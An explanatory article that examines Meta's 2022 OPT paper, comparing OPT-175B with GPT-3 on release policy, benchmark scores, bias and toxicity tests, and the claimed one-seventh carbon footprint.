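# The 2022 OPT paper by Susan Zhang and colleagues: its claims against GPT-3 and how they held up

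## What did the OPT paper release, and what did it claim?

OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers) is a suite of language models that Meta AI released in May 2022. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Meta built them to match GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI had presented two years earlier. *OPT* (2022), the technical report by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, claims in its abstract that the largest model, OPT-175B, "is comparable to GPT-3" and that its development had one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint.

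### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is a program that estimates which token, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. It writes longer passages by adding a token to the text and repeating the estimate. Hugging Face's *OPT*, a download page for one of the models, lists a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. The numbers inside the model that determine its estimates are called parameters, or weights, and they start out random. Training adjusts them over billions of tokens of text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. GPT-3 and OPT both use a neural-network design called the transformer.

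Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt instead. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, with no worked example. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can process at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Because the setting affects the score, a comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested in the same setting, and preferably with the same wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their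 discussion of limitations.

### Access to GPT-3 in early 2022

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. It sold access through an API, which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; models of this size were too expensive and difficult for most organisations to run; and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which would be impossible once others had a copy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*, the cheapest paid plan from October 2020 cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, roughly 3,000 pages of text. New customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, when OpenAI opened the service to developers in all supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

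A researcher with an account could record GPT-3's response to any prompt, but could not read its parameters or trace the calculation behind an answer. Researchers also could not be sure they were testing the same model twice, since OpenAI told customers that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology. The largest model in the API, called Davinci, may have differed from the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) had already objected that API-only access raised questions of accessibility and replicability for research.

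Some models were open to inspection, but most were much smaller than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues mention a 20-billion-parameter model from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and earlier Meta models of up to 13 billion parameters. Meta had also released a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but it was "sparse", using only a fraction of them for any one token. According to Dawn's *Facebook-owner Meta opens access to AI large language model* (2022), Meta described OPT-175B as the first 175-billion-parameter language model available to the broader research community.

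### Susan Zhang and her co-authors

Susan Zhang was a research engineer at Meta when the paper appeared and was still one in March 2023, according to the speaker biography that Fu posted in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023). Before joining Meta, she designed photonic chips, which compute with light, at Luminous Computing and built data infrastructure at Unity Technologies. She also worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model OPT was meant to match, scaling up reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2019 paper she wrote with Christopher Berner and Greg Brockman, and Berner also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

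The OPT paper has 19 authors. Zhang, Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal share first authorship, and the list of contributions credits Zhang alone with the initial planning. It also lists her under training infrastructure and early trials, training and monitoring OPT-175B, training the smaller models, writing, preparing the code for release, and responsible AI conduct, but not under evaluation. Xian Li, Xi Victoria Lin, Todor Mihaylov, Roller and Anjali Sridhar ran the language tests behind the comparison with GPT-3, so the performance claim rests on their work as well as Zhang's.

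### The models

Zhang and colleagues write that they present eight models, but their table of architectures lists nine. The two smallest have 125 and 350 million parameters, and the rest have 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13, 30, 66 and 175 billion. Seven of these sizes match GPT-3 models. The team left out GPT-3's 760-million-parameter size and added models with 30 and 66 billion parameters, which fall between GPT-3's two largest sizes, 13 and 175 billion.

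Zhang and colleagues also largely copied the GPT-3 architecture and training settings of Brown and colleagues, for transparency and to reduce the risk of unstable training. The largest versions of the two models compare as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96 | 96 |
| Width (numbers that represent each token) | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
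| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Planned length of training | 300 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |

An attention head is a component that relates each token to the tokens before it. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its weights, and the learning rate sets how large each adjustment is. OPT's peak learning rate was twice GPT-3's, but the engineers had to lower it when training became unstable. The attention mechanisms also differ. GPT-3 alternates layers in which a token can draw on all earlier tokens with layers in which it draws mainly on nearby ones, and the description of OPT does not include this alternation.

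### The training text

The larger difference lies in what the models read. Zhang and colleagues assembled about 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes of mostly English text, from existing collections:

- Data behind RoBERTa, an earlier language model: more than 10,000 unpublished books, a set of story-like web pages, and news articles that the team extended to September 2021.
- Part of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The team kept eight components, among them Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, US patent documents, film subtitles and general web pages. It dropped other components because they made training less stable in trials with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, or because it judged them unsuitable.
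- Comments from the discussion site Reddit. A Reddit thread branches like a tree, and the team kept only the longest chain of replies in each, which cut this source by about 66%.

The team then removed near-duplicates by filtering out documents that had a Jaccard similarity of 0.95 or above with another document. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements that two documents share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two together, so a value of 1 means that the two sets of elements are identical. The team found the Pile "particularly full" of duplicates.

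OPT was trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 180 billion, so training covered the corpus about 1.7 times on average. The paper gives no separate figure for each source. Brown and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but sampled them unevenly from a pool of about 499 billion. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages, which made up most of the pool. OPT's corpus was a little over a third the size of GPT-3's, and a large share of it was unmoderated conversation. Because the architectures were so close, the training text is the first thing to examine when explaining any difference in the models' behaviour, though the learning rate and the interruptions to training could also have played a part.

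### Who could get what

On 3 May 2022 anyone could download the seven models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The 66-billion-parameter model followed on 23 May, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022). OPT-175B itself was available only on request. Meta's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), by Zhang and two co-authors, offered it to academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Successful applicants still needed the hardware to run the model, which took at least 16 Nvidia V100 processors in Meta's own set-up.

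Zhang explained in a later post that Meta's staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industrial laboratory email address, and described their intended research at length. By 26 July 2022, Meta (2022) had granted access to 668 entities.

The same non-commercial licence covers every model in the suite, including those that anyone can download. Under Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), users may copy, modify and share the models for non-commercial research. They may not use the models or their output for commercial or production purposes, military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance, research into surveillance, or biometric processing. Meta may end the licence at any time by giving notice. The models are not "open source" in the usual sense, which allows commercial use, although The Decoder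 reports that Meta applied the term to the 66-billion-parameter model.

Meta also published metaseq, the code the team used to train the models, and a logbook of the day-to-day training effort, which is 114 pages long according to Glenn Lockwood's reference note *OPT-175B*. Zhang and colleagues call the code the "final source of truth" for many details that the paper leaves out. The main thing they held back was the assembled training corpus. In the datasheet attached to the paper, they answer "Not at this time" to the question of whether Meta would distribute the dataset to third parties. They add that the component collections are publicly available. An outside group could therefore gather similar text and follow the described steps, but could not check that it had the same 180 billion tokens or search the exact corpus for test questions that OPT might have seen in training.

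### The authors' reasons

To justify the release, *OPT* argues that only a few well-funded laboratories could examine a large language model in full, and that this had slowed work on known problems such as bias, toxic output and unreliability. Zhang and her colleagues wanted the whole research community to define what counts as risk or harm, which they thought required access to the models. A range of sizes trained on the same text would let others study the effect of scale alone. Sharing the weights would spare other groups the computation and emissions of training such a model again, and the logbook would show how much human labour a large training run takes, which earlier publications had generally omitted.

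Both companies cited misuse but drew different conclusions. OpenAI held that it was safer to keep the weights private because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Meta answered that researchers without direct access cannot easily design ways to detect and reduce harm, which leaves that work to whoever can afford a model of this size. Each argument identifies a real drawback of the other policy. Meta's compromise was to screen applicants for the largest model and bind them with a licence, but a licence works only on people who respect it or whom Meta can find. OpenAI (2024) later conceded part of Meta's point, writing that openly released weights had helped academic research on the internals of AI models, but maintained that API access had let it study and reduce risks that it discovered after release.

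Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". OPT-175B often failed to carry out direct instructions and wrote a simulated dialogue around them instead. It also got stuck in repetitive loops, made factual errors, and readily produced toxic language and stereotypes, even from fairly innocuous prompts. The team had applied no remedies for toxicity or bias because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They also thought this kind of training data needed closer scrutiny than it got under the prevailing practice of training on as much text as possible with little selection.

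### The claims to test

Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that OPT-175B is comparable to GPT-3, and in the introduction that they trained the suite to "roughly match" the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 models. They set no threshold for either phrase, so whether the claim holds depends on which tests one counts, in which setting, and whether one compares OPT-175B with the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper or with Davinci.

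The claim that OPT-175B required one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint to develop rests on estimates of 75 metric tons of CO2eq (carbon dioxide equivalent, the common unit for greenhouse gases) for OPT-175B and 500 for GPT-3. In the abstract, "develop" could mean the final training run alone, or that run plus the trials, failures and smaller models that came before and alongside it.

The last claim concerns access. Zhang and colleagues aim to "fully and responsibly share" the models with interested researchers, and they expect those researchers to do work that GPT-3's API did not permit. The word "fully" is in some tension with the release itself, since researchers had to apply for OPT-175B and the corpus was not published. The expectation about research can be checked more directly, by looking at who obtained the models and what they learned with them.

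## How did OPT-175B compare with GPT-3 in the authors' own tests?

OPT-175B scored close to GPT-3 on average across a set of standard language tasks, which is the main evidence for the abstract's claim that the two models are "comparable". Their scores differed widely on some individual tasks, though, and the two teams may not have scored every task in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tested OPT-175B on conversation, hate speech, stereotypes and toxic output, where the results were more mixed.

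### How the language tests worked

The team tested OPT-175B on 16 tasks that Brown and colleagues had used to test GPT-3. Eight of them make up SuperGLUE, which Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (*SuperGLUE*, 2019) assembled from existing datasets. Each task has a fixed set of answers. The testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write its own answer.

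Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts and tried to reproduce OpenAI's test procedure. They compared their results mostly with the scores OpenAI had published in 2020, rather than running GPT-3 again. Their averages cover 14 of the 16 tasks. They left out WiC and MultiRC because they judged that these tasks unduly favoured one model or the other.

WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score about 50%, but Brown and colleagues reported a zero-shot score of 0% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues point out in a footnote that if a model is always wrong on a yes-or-no task, reversing its answers would make it always right, so the figure looks like a fault in the test. In MultiRC, a question about a passage can have several correct answers, and the model gets credit only if it labels every answer correctly. GPT-3's published zero-shot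 score was 27.6%, and OPT-175B scored 7.5%. Leaving out WiC therefore helped GPT-3's average, and leaving out MultiRC helped OPT's.

### Zero-shot results

The OPT paper shows scores for individual tasks only in charts. *OPT-IML* (2022), a later Meta paper about training OPT to follow instructions, lists OPT-175B's scores on 14 tasks with the same prompts. These include 12 of the 14 tasks in the OPT paper's averages, all except HellaSwag and ReCoRD. The table compares those 12 scores with GPT-3's published ones, as percentages of correct answers.

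| Task | What the model must choose | GPT-3 zero-shot | OPT-175B zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | OPT-175B few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | The right ending for a short story | 83.2 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| PIQA | The answer to a question about everyday physics | 81.0 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| ARC Easy | The answer to a school science question | 68.8 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 76.8 |
| ARC Challenge | The same, with harder questions | 51.4 | 44.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
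| OpenBookQA | The answer to a science question | 57.6 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| Winograd | The noun that a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| WinoGrande | The same, with harder sentences | 70.2 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage | 60.5 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 46.4 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 70.0 |
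| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | 91.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 63.5 | 60.3 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| WSC | The noun that a pronoun refers to (SuperGLUE version) | 65.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Average of the 12 | | 68.9 | 66.3 | 76.9 | 75.8 |

On these tasks GPT-3 leads by 2.6 points zero-shot. WSC and ARC Challenge account for about two thirds of that gap.

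Zhang and colleagues say that in zero-shot tests OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks, did worse on three, and gave unpredictable results on three more (CB, BoolQ and WSC). They add that OPT always beat GPT-3 on WiC. That makes 17 tasks, but they tested only 16. They name just two of the three weaker tasks, ARC Challenge and MultiRC. If there were only two, the total is right. The third could also be RTE, which they place outside the 10 well-matched tasks when they discuss the few-shot results, but then only nine matches remain. The discrepancy matters little for the averages, but readers cannot tell from the text exactly which tasks the authors counted as matches.

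They use "unpredictable" to mean that larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones in either family. They blame the small test sets, which had 56 examples for CB, 277 for BoolQ and 104 for WSC. The standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/n), is nearly 7 points for CB and nearly 5 for WSC. GPT-3's few-shot score on CB also differed between test sets, at 82.1% on the 56 examples and 75.6% on a separate set of 250.

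For BoolQ, this explanation seems to rest on a mistake. Wang and colleagues list 3,270 validation examples for BoolQ and 278 for RTE, so the figure of 277 probably belongs to RTE. With 3,270 examples, the standard error is below 1 point. A better explanation for BoolQ is Zhang and colleagues' observation that both model families score about what a model would get by always giving the more common answer, so a slight shift in probabilities can flip many answers at once. Chance also only partly explains the WSC result, where the models differ by 14 points, or about 15 questions. That is roughly twice the standard error of the difference if one treats the two scores as independent.

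Scoring may explain part of the gap on ARC Challenge. For ARC, Brown and colleagues adjusted each answer's probability for how likely the answer was without the question, which stops a model from favouring answers just because they are common phrases. The OPT paper does not mention whether Meta did the same.

### One-shot and few-shot results

Zhang and colleagues write in the main text that OPT models "perform similarly" to GPT-3 models on average in the one-shot and few-shot tests, but in the caption to the chart of the same averages, they write that OPT "lags behind".

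At the largest size, the few-shot scores in the table fit both descriptions. OPT-175B scored lower than GPT-3 on 10 of the 12 tasks, but by 1 point or less on eight of them. Its largest deficit was 12.1 points on CB, or about seven questions, while it led by 6.7 points on ARC Easy. The average gap is 1.1 points, less than half the zero-shot gap.

The two models also received different numbers of examples in the few-shot tests. According to *OPT-IML*, the OPT tests used 32 worked examples, or fewer where 32 would have made the prompt too long. Brown and colleagues used 32 for the SuperGLUE tasks, 70 for StoryCloze, 100 for OpenBookQA and seven for Winograd. GPT-3 therefore had more examples to learn from on several tasks.

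### Whether the two sets of scores are comparable

Zhang and colleagues may not have tested OPT-175B the same way OpenAI tested GPT-3, which affects the whole comparison. On MultiRC, they tested Davinci, the API version of GPT-3, with their own procedure and could not reproduce the published GPT-3 score. They inferred that OpenAI had evaluated the task differently. They also suspected that their set-up for the one-shot and few-shot tests "may differ significantly" from OpenAI's.

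Every row of the table compares a score from Meta's procedure with one from OpenAI's, so a gap can come from the models, the procedures or both. A close match could also result from two differences that cancel out. Running Davinci through Meta's procedure on all 16 tasks would have removed much of this doubt, although Davinci may not be identical to the 2020 model. The paper reports such a check only for MultiRC.

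The wording of the prompts matters at least as much. *OPT-IML* reports further zero-shot tests of OPT-175B on some of the same datasets. With GPT-3's prompts, the model chose the right story ending 82.9% of the time. Its average score over several prompts from the public collection PromptSource was 57.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On WinoGrande it fell from 73.7% to 50.1%. *OPT-IML* attributes the higher scores to "prompt engineering", since OpenAI had searched for wording that worked well and Meta adopted the resulting prompts. OPT-175B therefore matched GPT-3 on one favourable set of prompts, and may not match it on others.

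The models may also have seen some of the test questions during training. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for overlaps with each test, removed the affected questions and scored the model again. Most results barely changed, but the researchers marked the PIQA and Winograd scores as possibly inflated. On PIQA, they flagged 29% of the examples, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest than on the full test. Zhang and colleagues report no such search for the 16 tasks. According to their datasheet, part of their training text was chosen for its resemblance to Winograd questions, although OPT-175B still scored slightly below GPT-3 on Winograd.

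### Conversation

The team also tested OPT-175B, but not GPT-3, on five collections of written conversations, so these results cannot support the claim that the two models are comparable. Instead, the team compared OPT-175B with three much smaller chat models. BlenderBot 1 and R2C2 BlenderBot had been fine-tuned on such conversations, while Reddit 2.7B and OPT-175B had not.

The main measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the words of the real human reply. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The team adjusted the scores for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

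| Perplexity on | Reddit 2.7B | BlenderBot 1 | R2C2 BlenderBot | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 21.0 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.6 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 17.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| Wizard of Internet | 18.0 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 |

OPT-175B easily beat Reddit 2.7B and came close to the fine-tuned models. It had the best perplexity on Wizard of Internet, on which none of the models had been fine-tuned. On the second measure, word overlap between the model's reply and the human one, OPT-175B trailed both BlenderBot models on every collection except ConvAI2, where it beat BlenderBot 1 by .185 to .183.

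The ConvAI2 result surprised the authors, who suspected that the conversations might have leaked into the training text. They searched that text for the first ConvAI2 conversation and did not find it, but searching for only one conversation gives weak evidence. ConvAI2's unpublished test set was a better check, and OPT-175B reached a perplexity of 10.7 on it, practically the same as before. It also scored 9.7 on part of MultiSessionChat, a similar collection released after the web pages in the training text had been gathered. These two results make leakage an unlikely explanation.

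Zhang and colleagues conclude that OPT-175B has a strong ability to "maintain a consistent persona" in conversation. Their two measures support this only indirectly, because they compare the model's predictions or replies with what a person wrote and don't check whether the model contradicts itself.

### Bias and toxicity

For most of these tests the team ran Davinci itself, because the GPT-3 paper contained no results for them.

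In the hate speech test, the model had to decide whether a statement was racist or sexist. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged statements that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful statements that the model flags). It runs from 0 to 1 (best).

| Setting | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | .628 | .667 |
| One-shot | .616 | .713 |
| Few-shot, yes or no | .354 | .759 |
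| Few-shot, yes, no or neither | .672 | .812 |

OPT-175B did better throughout. Davinci's score oddly dropped to .354 when it was given more examples, which may reflect a poor fit between the prompt and the model more than an inability to recognise hate speech. To explain OPT's lead, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Davinci interface may contain safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, and that OPT's training on a large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion may have taught it to recognise such language.

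Two further tests measure stereotypes. One, CrowS-Pairs, presents pairs of sentences and records how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical one. A model with no preference would score 50, and higher scores indicate more bias. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 67.2. OPT-175B did worse in seven of the nine categories, equally well on disability and better only on religion. The authors again suggest that Reddit training data may be the cause, citing earlier evidence that it contains more stereotypes and discriminatory text than sources such as Wikipedia.

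StereoSet measures bias and general language ability separately. Its language score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful continuation as more likely than a meaningless one. Its stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which the model rates a stereotypical continuation as more likely than an anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal is 50. The combined score is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50, so a perfect model would get 100.

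On StereoSet, Davinci's combined score was slightly higher than OPT-175B's, at 60.8 against 60.0. OPT-175B showed less stereotyping, with a stereotype score of 59.9 against 60.8, but it scored lower on language ability, at 74.8 against 77.6. OPT-175B was therefore less biased than Davinci by StereoSet's stereotype score but more biased on CrowS-Pairs, and the differences on both tests were small.

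The toxicity result is clearer. OPT-175B produced toxic text at a higher rate than Davinci or PaLM, a large Google model. The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, had each model continue every prompt 25 times, and measured how likely the continuations were to be toxic. All three models produced more toxic text when the prompts were more toxic. The authors suspect that Reddit text in the training data made OPT-175B both better at detecting toxic language and more prone to produce it. This is plausible, but they did not train a model without Reddit to test it. Davinci's safety controls could also have contributed to the gap, though the authors mention them only in connection with hate speech.

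The last tests measured how unsafe OPT-175B's replies were in conversation, so lower scores are better. They again compared it with chat models, not GPT-3.

| Type of conversation | Reddit 2.7B | BlenderBot 1 | R2C2 BlenderBot | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | .300 | .028 | .022 | .033 |
| Realistic | .261 | .150 | .133 | .261 |
| Unsafe | .450 | .250 | .289 | .567 |
| Adversarial | .439 | .194 | .222 | .283 |

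Zhang and colleagues describe OPT-175B as similar to Reddit 2.7B and "marginally better" in the safe and adversarial settings. This understates its advantage in the safe setting, where its score was about one ninth of Reddit 2.7B's (lower is better). In the unsafe setting, it had the worst score of the four models. They recommend fine-tuning OPT-175B on selected conversations before further experiments with it as a chat model.

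### What "comparable" can mean

When OPT-175B chose among given answers to GPT-3's own prompts, its average score was within about 3 points of GPT-3's published results, and the gap was smaller when the prompts included worked examples. These results reasonably support the claim that the models "roughly match", but not the "parity" that the authors claim in their discussion of limitations, since OPT-175B was usually a little behind and sometimes far behind.

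The claim also covers only part of what GPT-3 could do. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on tasks in which the model must write the answer itself, including general-knowledge questions, translation, arithmetic and unscrambling words, but Zhang and colleagues report no scores for OPT-175B on any of these. The word "comparable" also doesn't apply to toxic output, on which OPT-175B was measurably worse than Davinci.

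### Weaknesses the authors describe

Some of these gaps appear in the sample outputs at the end of the paper, which the team picked to illustrate both successes and failures. OPT-175B added small numbers correctly but gave 12 × 9 as 102 and 12 ÷ 3 as 9. GPT-3 was also weak at multiplication, with 29.2% correct on two-digit problems in the few-shot setting, but a handful of chosen examples is not enough to compare the two models. OPT-175B wrote entertaining poems but rarely managed rhyme or metre. In a programming example, changing a variable's name changed the code it wrote.

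Choosing each next token partly at random reduced OPT-175B's repetitive loops without eliminating them. The authors warn that the model's factual errors could be particularly harmful in health care and science, and suggest letting it look up information in outside sources.

Zhang and colleagues expected OPT-175B's difficulty with direct questions and instructions to ease with further training on examples of instructions being followed. *OPT-IML* later tried this, raising the model's average score on 14 of the language tasks from 61.4% to 68.2% with no worked examples in the prompt, but only from 69.9% to 70.3% with 32.

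## Was the carbon footprint one seventh of GPT-3's?

The ratio is about right for the two final training runs. Zhang and colleagues give footprints of 75 tons for OPT and 500 tons for GPT-3, which is 6.7 times as much. But much of the saving came from newer chips and cleaner electricity, and neither figure includes the trials that came before the final run. The estimates therefore don't support the abstract's claim that OPT took one seventh of the carbon footprint to "develop".

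### The amount of computation

Training OPT-175B needed about as much arithmetic as training GPT-3. Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Both models had 175 billion parameters and a planned 300 billion training tokens, so each run needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives almost the same total for GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³.

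Lockwood's note *OPT-175B* cites a higher total from Meta, 4.3 × 10²³. The total is probably higher because the chips saved memory by discarding intermediate results while making a prediction and calculating them again when adjusting the parameters, which takes eight operations instead of six. That gives 4.2 × 10²³, and the attention calculations, which the rule of thumb ignores, add about 3%. The sum is so close to Meta's total that the total probably excludes work repeated after crashes.

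Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 4.3 × 10²³ operations take 34 days, or 33 days on 1,024 chips, the other chip count that Lockwood found in Meta's documents.

### Newer chips

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, the generation before the A100. The table compares OpenAI's run, as Patterson and colleagues describe it, with an ideal OPT run without interruptions.

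| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B (ideal run) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 V100 | 992 to 1,024 A100 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 125 | 312 |
| Achieved speed per chip | 24.6 | 147, or about 108 without repeated calculations |
| Training time | 14.8 days | 33 to 34 days |
| Chip-hours | 3.55 million | 0.81 million |
| Energy | 1,287 MWh | 324 MWh |

Excluding the repeated calculations, each A100 did 4.4 times as much useful work per second as each V100. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of about 1.8 arises because the A100s ran at about 35% of their peak speed, while the V100s ran at 20%.

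Meta's software contributed to the second factor. It combined Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which divides the model's parameters among the chips, with Nvidia's tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within a layer across several chips. Meta reported that this combination ran about 17% faster than the speed Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. The A100s also had more memory, so the model fitted on fewer chips, which can reduce the time they spend exchanging data.

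Meta's announcement attributes the one-seventh footprint to these two pieces of software. The paper also credits the "latest generation of NVIDIA hardware", which is fairer. Neither gives the electricity supply as a reason, although it made a large difference to the result.

### From electricity to carbon

To estimate a training run's emissions, researchers multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the power each one drew. They then add the data centre's overhead, mainly cooling, and multiply the total energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity.

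OpenAI measured an average of 330 watts per chip for GPT-3, including each chip's share of the surrounding machine. Patterson and colleagues added 10% for overhead, which brought the total to 1,287 MWh. They used the average carbon intensity of US electricity, 429 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, for the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained the model. This gave 552 tons, about three times the emissions of a full passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

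The OPT paper gives only the final figure of 75 tons. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, list energy use of 324 MWh and a carbon intensity of 231 grams per kilowatt-hour for OPT-175B. By their figures, GPT-3 used 4.0 times as much energy, and its electricity was 1.9 times as carbon-intensive. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives GPT-3 a footprint about 7.4 times as large. If their electricity had been equally carbon-intensive, OPT-175B's footprint would have been about a quarter of GPT-3's.

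OPT's energy figure of 324 MWh looks like a calculation for an uninterrupted run. An A100 chip is rated at 400 watts, and 1,024 of them running at that power for 33 days would use 324 MWh, as would 992 running for 34 days. Neither calculation includes data-centre overhead, and Luccioni and colleagues report that the OPT team confirmed leaving it out. Luccioni's team used the same method for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research project, multiplying its chip-hours by 400 watts to get 433 MWh. But BLOOM's training took 118 days in all, while OPT's 324 MWh covers only the 33 or 34 days its run would have taken without interruption.

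OPT's carbon intensity is less certain. The OPT paper doesn't state it, and Luccioni and colleagues may have derived their figure of 231 grams per kilowatt-hour by dividing the published total of 75 tons by 324 MWh. If they did, multiplying that figure by the energy use to get 75 tons doesn't confirm the total. Their table also lists OPT's emissions before overhead as 70 tons, which doesn't match their energy and carbon intensity figures.

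The location of the training is also in some doubt. Luccioni and colleagues took OPT's overhead of 9% from Meta's sustainability report, but Lockwood infers from cloud-computing terms in the logbooks that Meta rented the chips from Microsoft's Azure service. If so, figures for Meta's own data centres may not apply.

*LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a later family of Meta models, recalculates OPT's emissions with overhead. It gives 82 tons at 231 grams per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 356 MWh. At the US average it uses for comparing models, 385 grams, the same energy would produce 137 tons. The ratio between GPT-3 and OPT-175B depends on which of these figures one compares:

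| Basis of comparison | GPT-3 (tons) | OPT-175B (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither includes overhead | 502 | 75 | 6.7 |
| Both include overhead | 552 | 82 | 6.7 |
| Only GPT-3 includes overhead | 552 | 75 | 7.4 |
| Both include overhead and use electricity at 385 g/kWh | 495 | 137 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues cite Patterson and colleagues for GPT-3's 500 tons, although that study gives 552. They may have removed the overhead to match their own estimate, or simply rounded. The two consistent comparisons that use each model's own electricity both give a ratio of 6.7, which is close enough to seven for an abstract.

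The larger uncertainty is the carbon intensity of GPT-3's electricity. Patterson and colleagues found that carbon intensity can vary five- to tenfold even within one country and one company, so a national average may be far off for a single data centre. If GPT-3's electricity had been as clean as OPT's, its footprint would have been 297 tons, not 552. BLOOM's training used a third more energy than the estimate for OPT-175B but emitted only 25 tons before overhead, because it ran in France on electricity at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's footprint at 220 tons, against a published range of 50 to 80, because its method assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

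### Three months of trials and restarts

The actual training was much less orderly than the ideal run. Zhang said in a December 2022 talk that five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?*, Teague's (2022) unofficial notes on a research workshop. The engineers calculated that training would take about 33 days, which left roughly two months to choose the settings and get the code working. According to the logbook, as quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour, or about $2.40 per chip.

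The engineers first tested their code and data on a smaller model, which revealed serious problems in the dataset. In the first month at full scale, they had about ten false starts. They began with settings from another project in their laboratory and moved towards those of GPT-3, often changing a setting and then changing it back. Some of this work was wasted because the tensor-parallel code contained a bug. Results from small models also did not reliably predict results from large ones. Zhang covered this problem in another talk, according to its abstract on @Scale (2022).

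Run 11 was the first attempt at the full training. After more instability, the team abandoned it for run 12, which produced the released model after many restarts. One logbook entry refers to attempt "12.52a".

Hardware failures caused many of the restarts. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service over two months, and they estimate at least 70 automatic restarts. At each manual restart, engineers ran diagnostic tests, removed faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Any progress since that checkpoint was lost. Teague notes that the team learned to keep a few chips in reserve, which may explain why Meta's documents mention both 992 and 1,024 chips.

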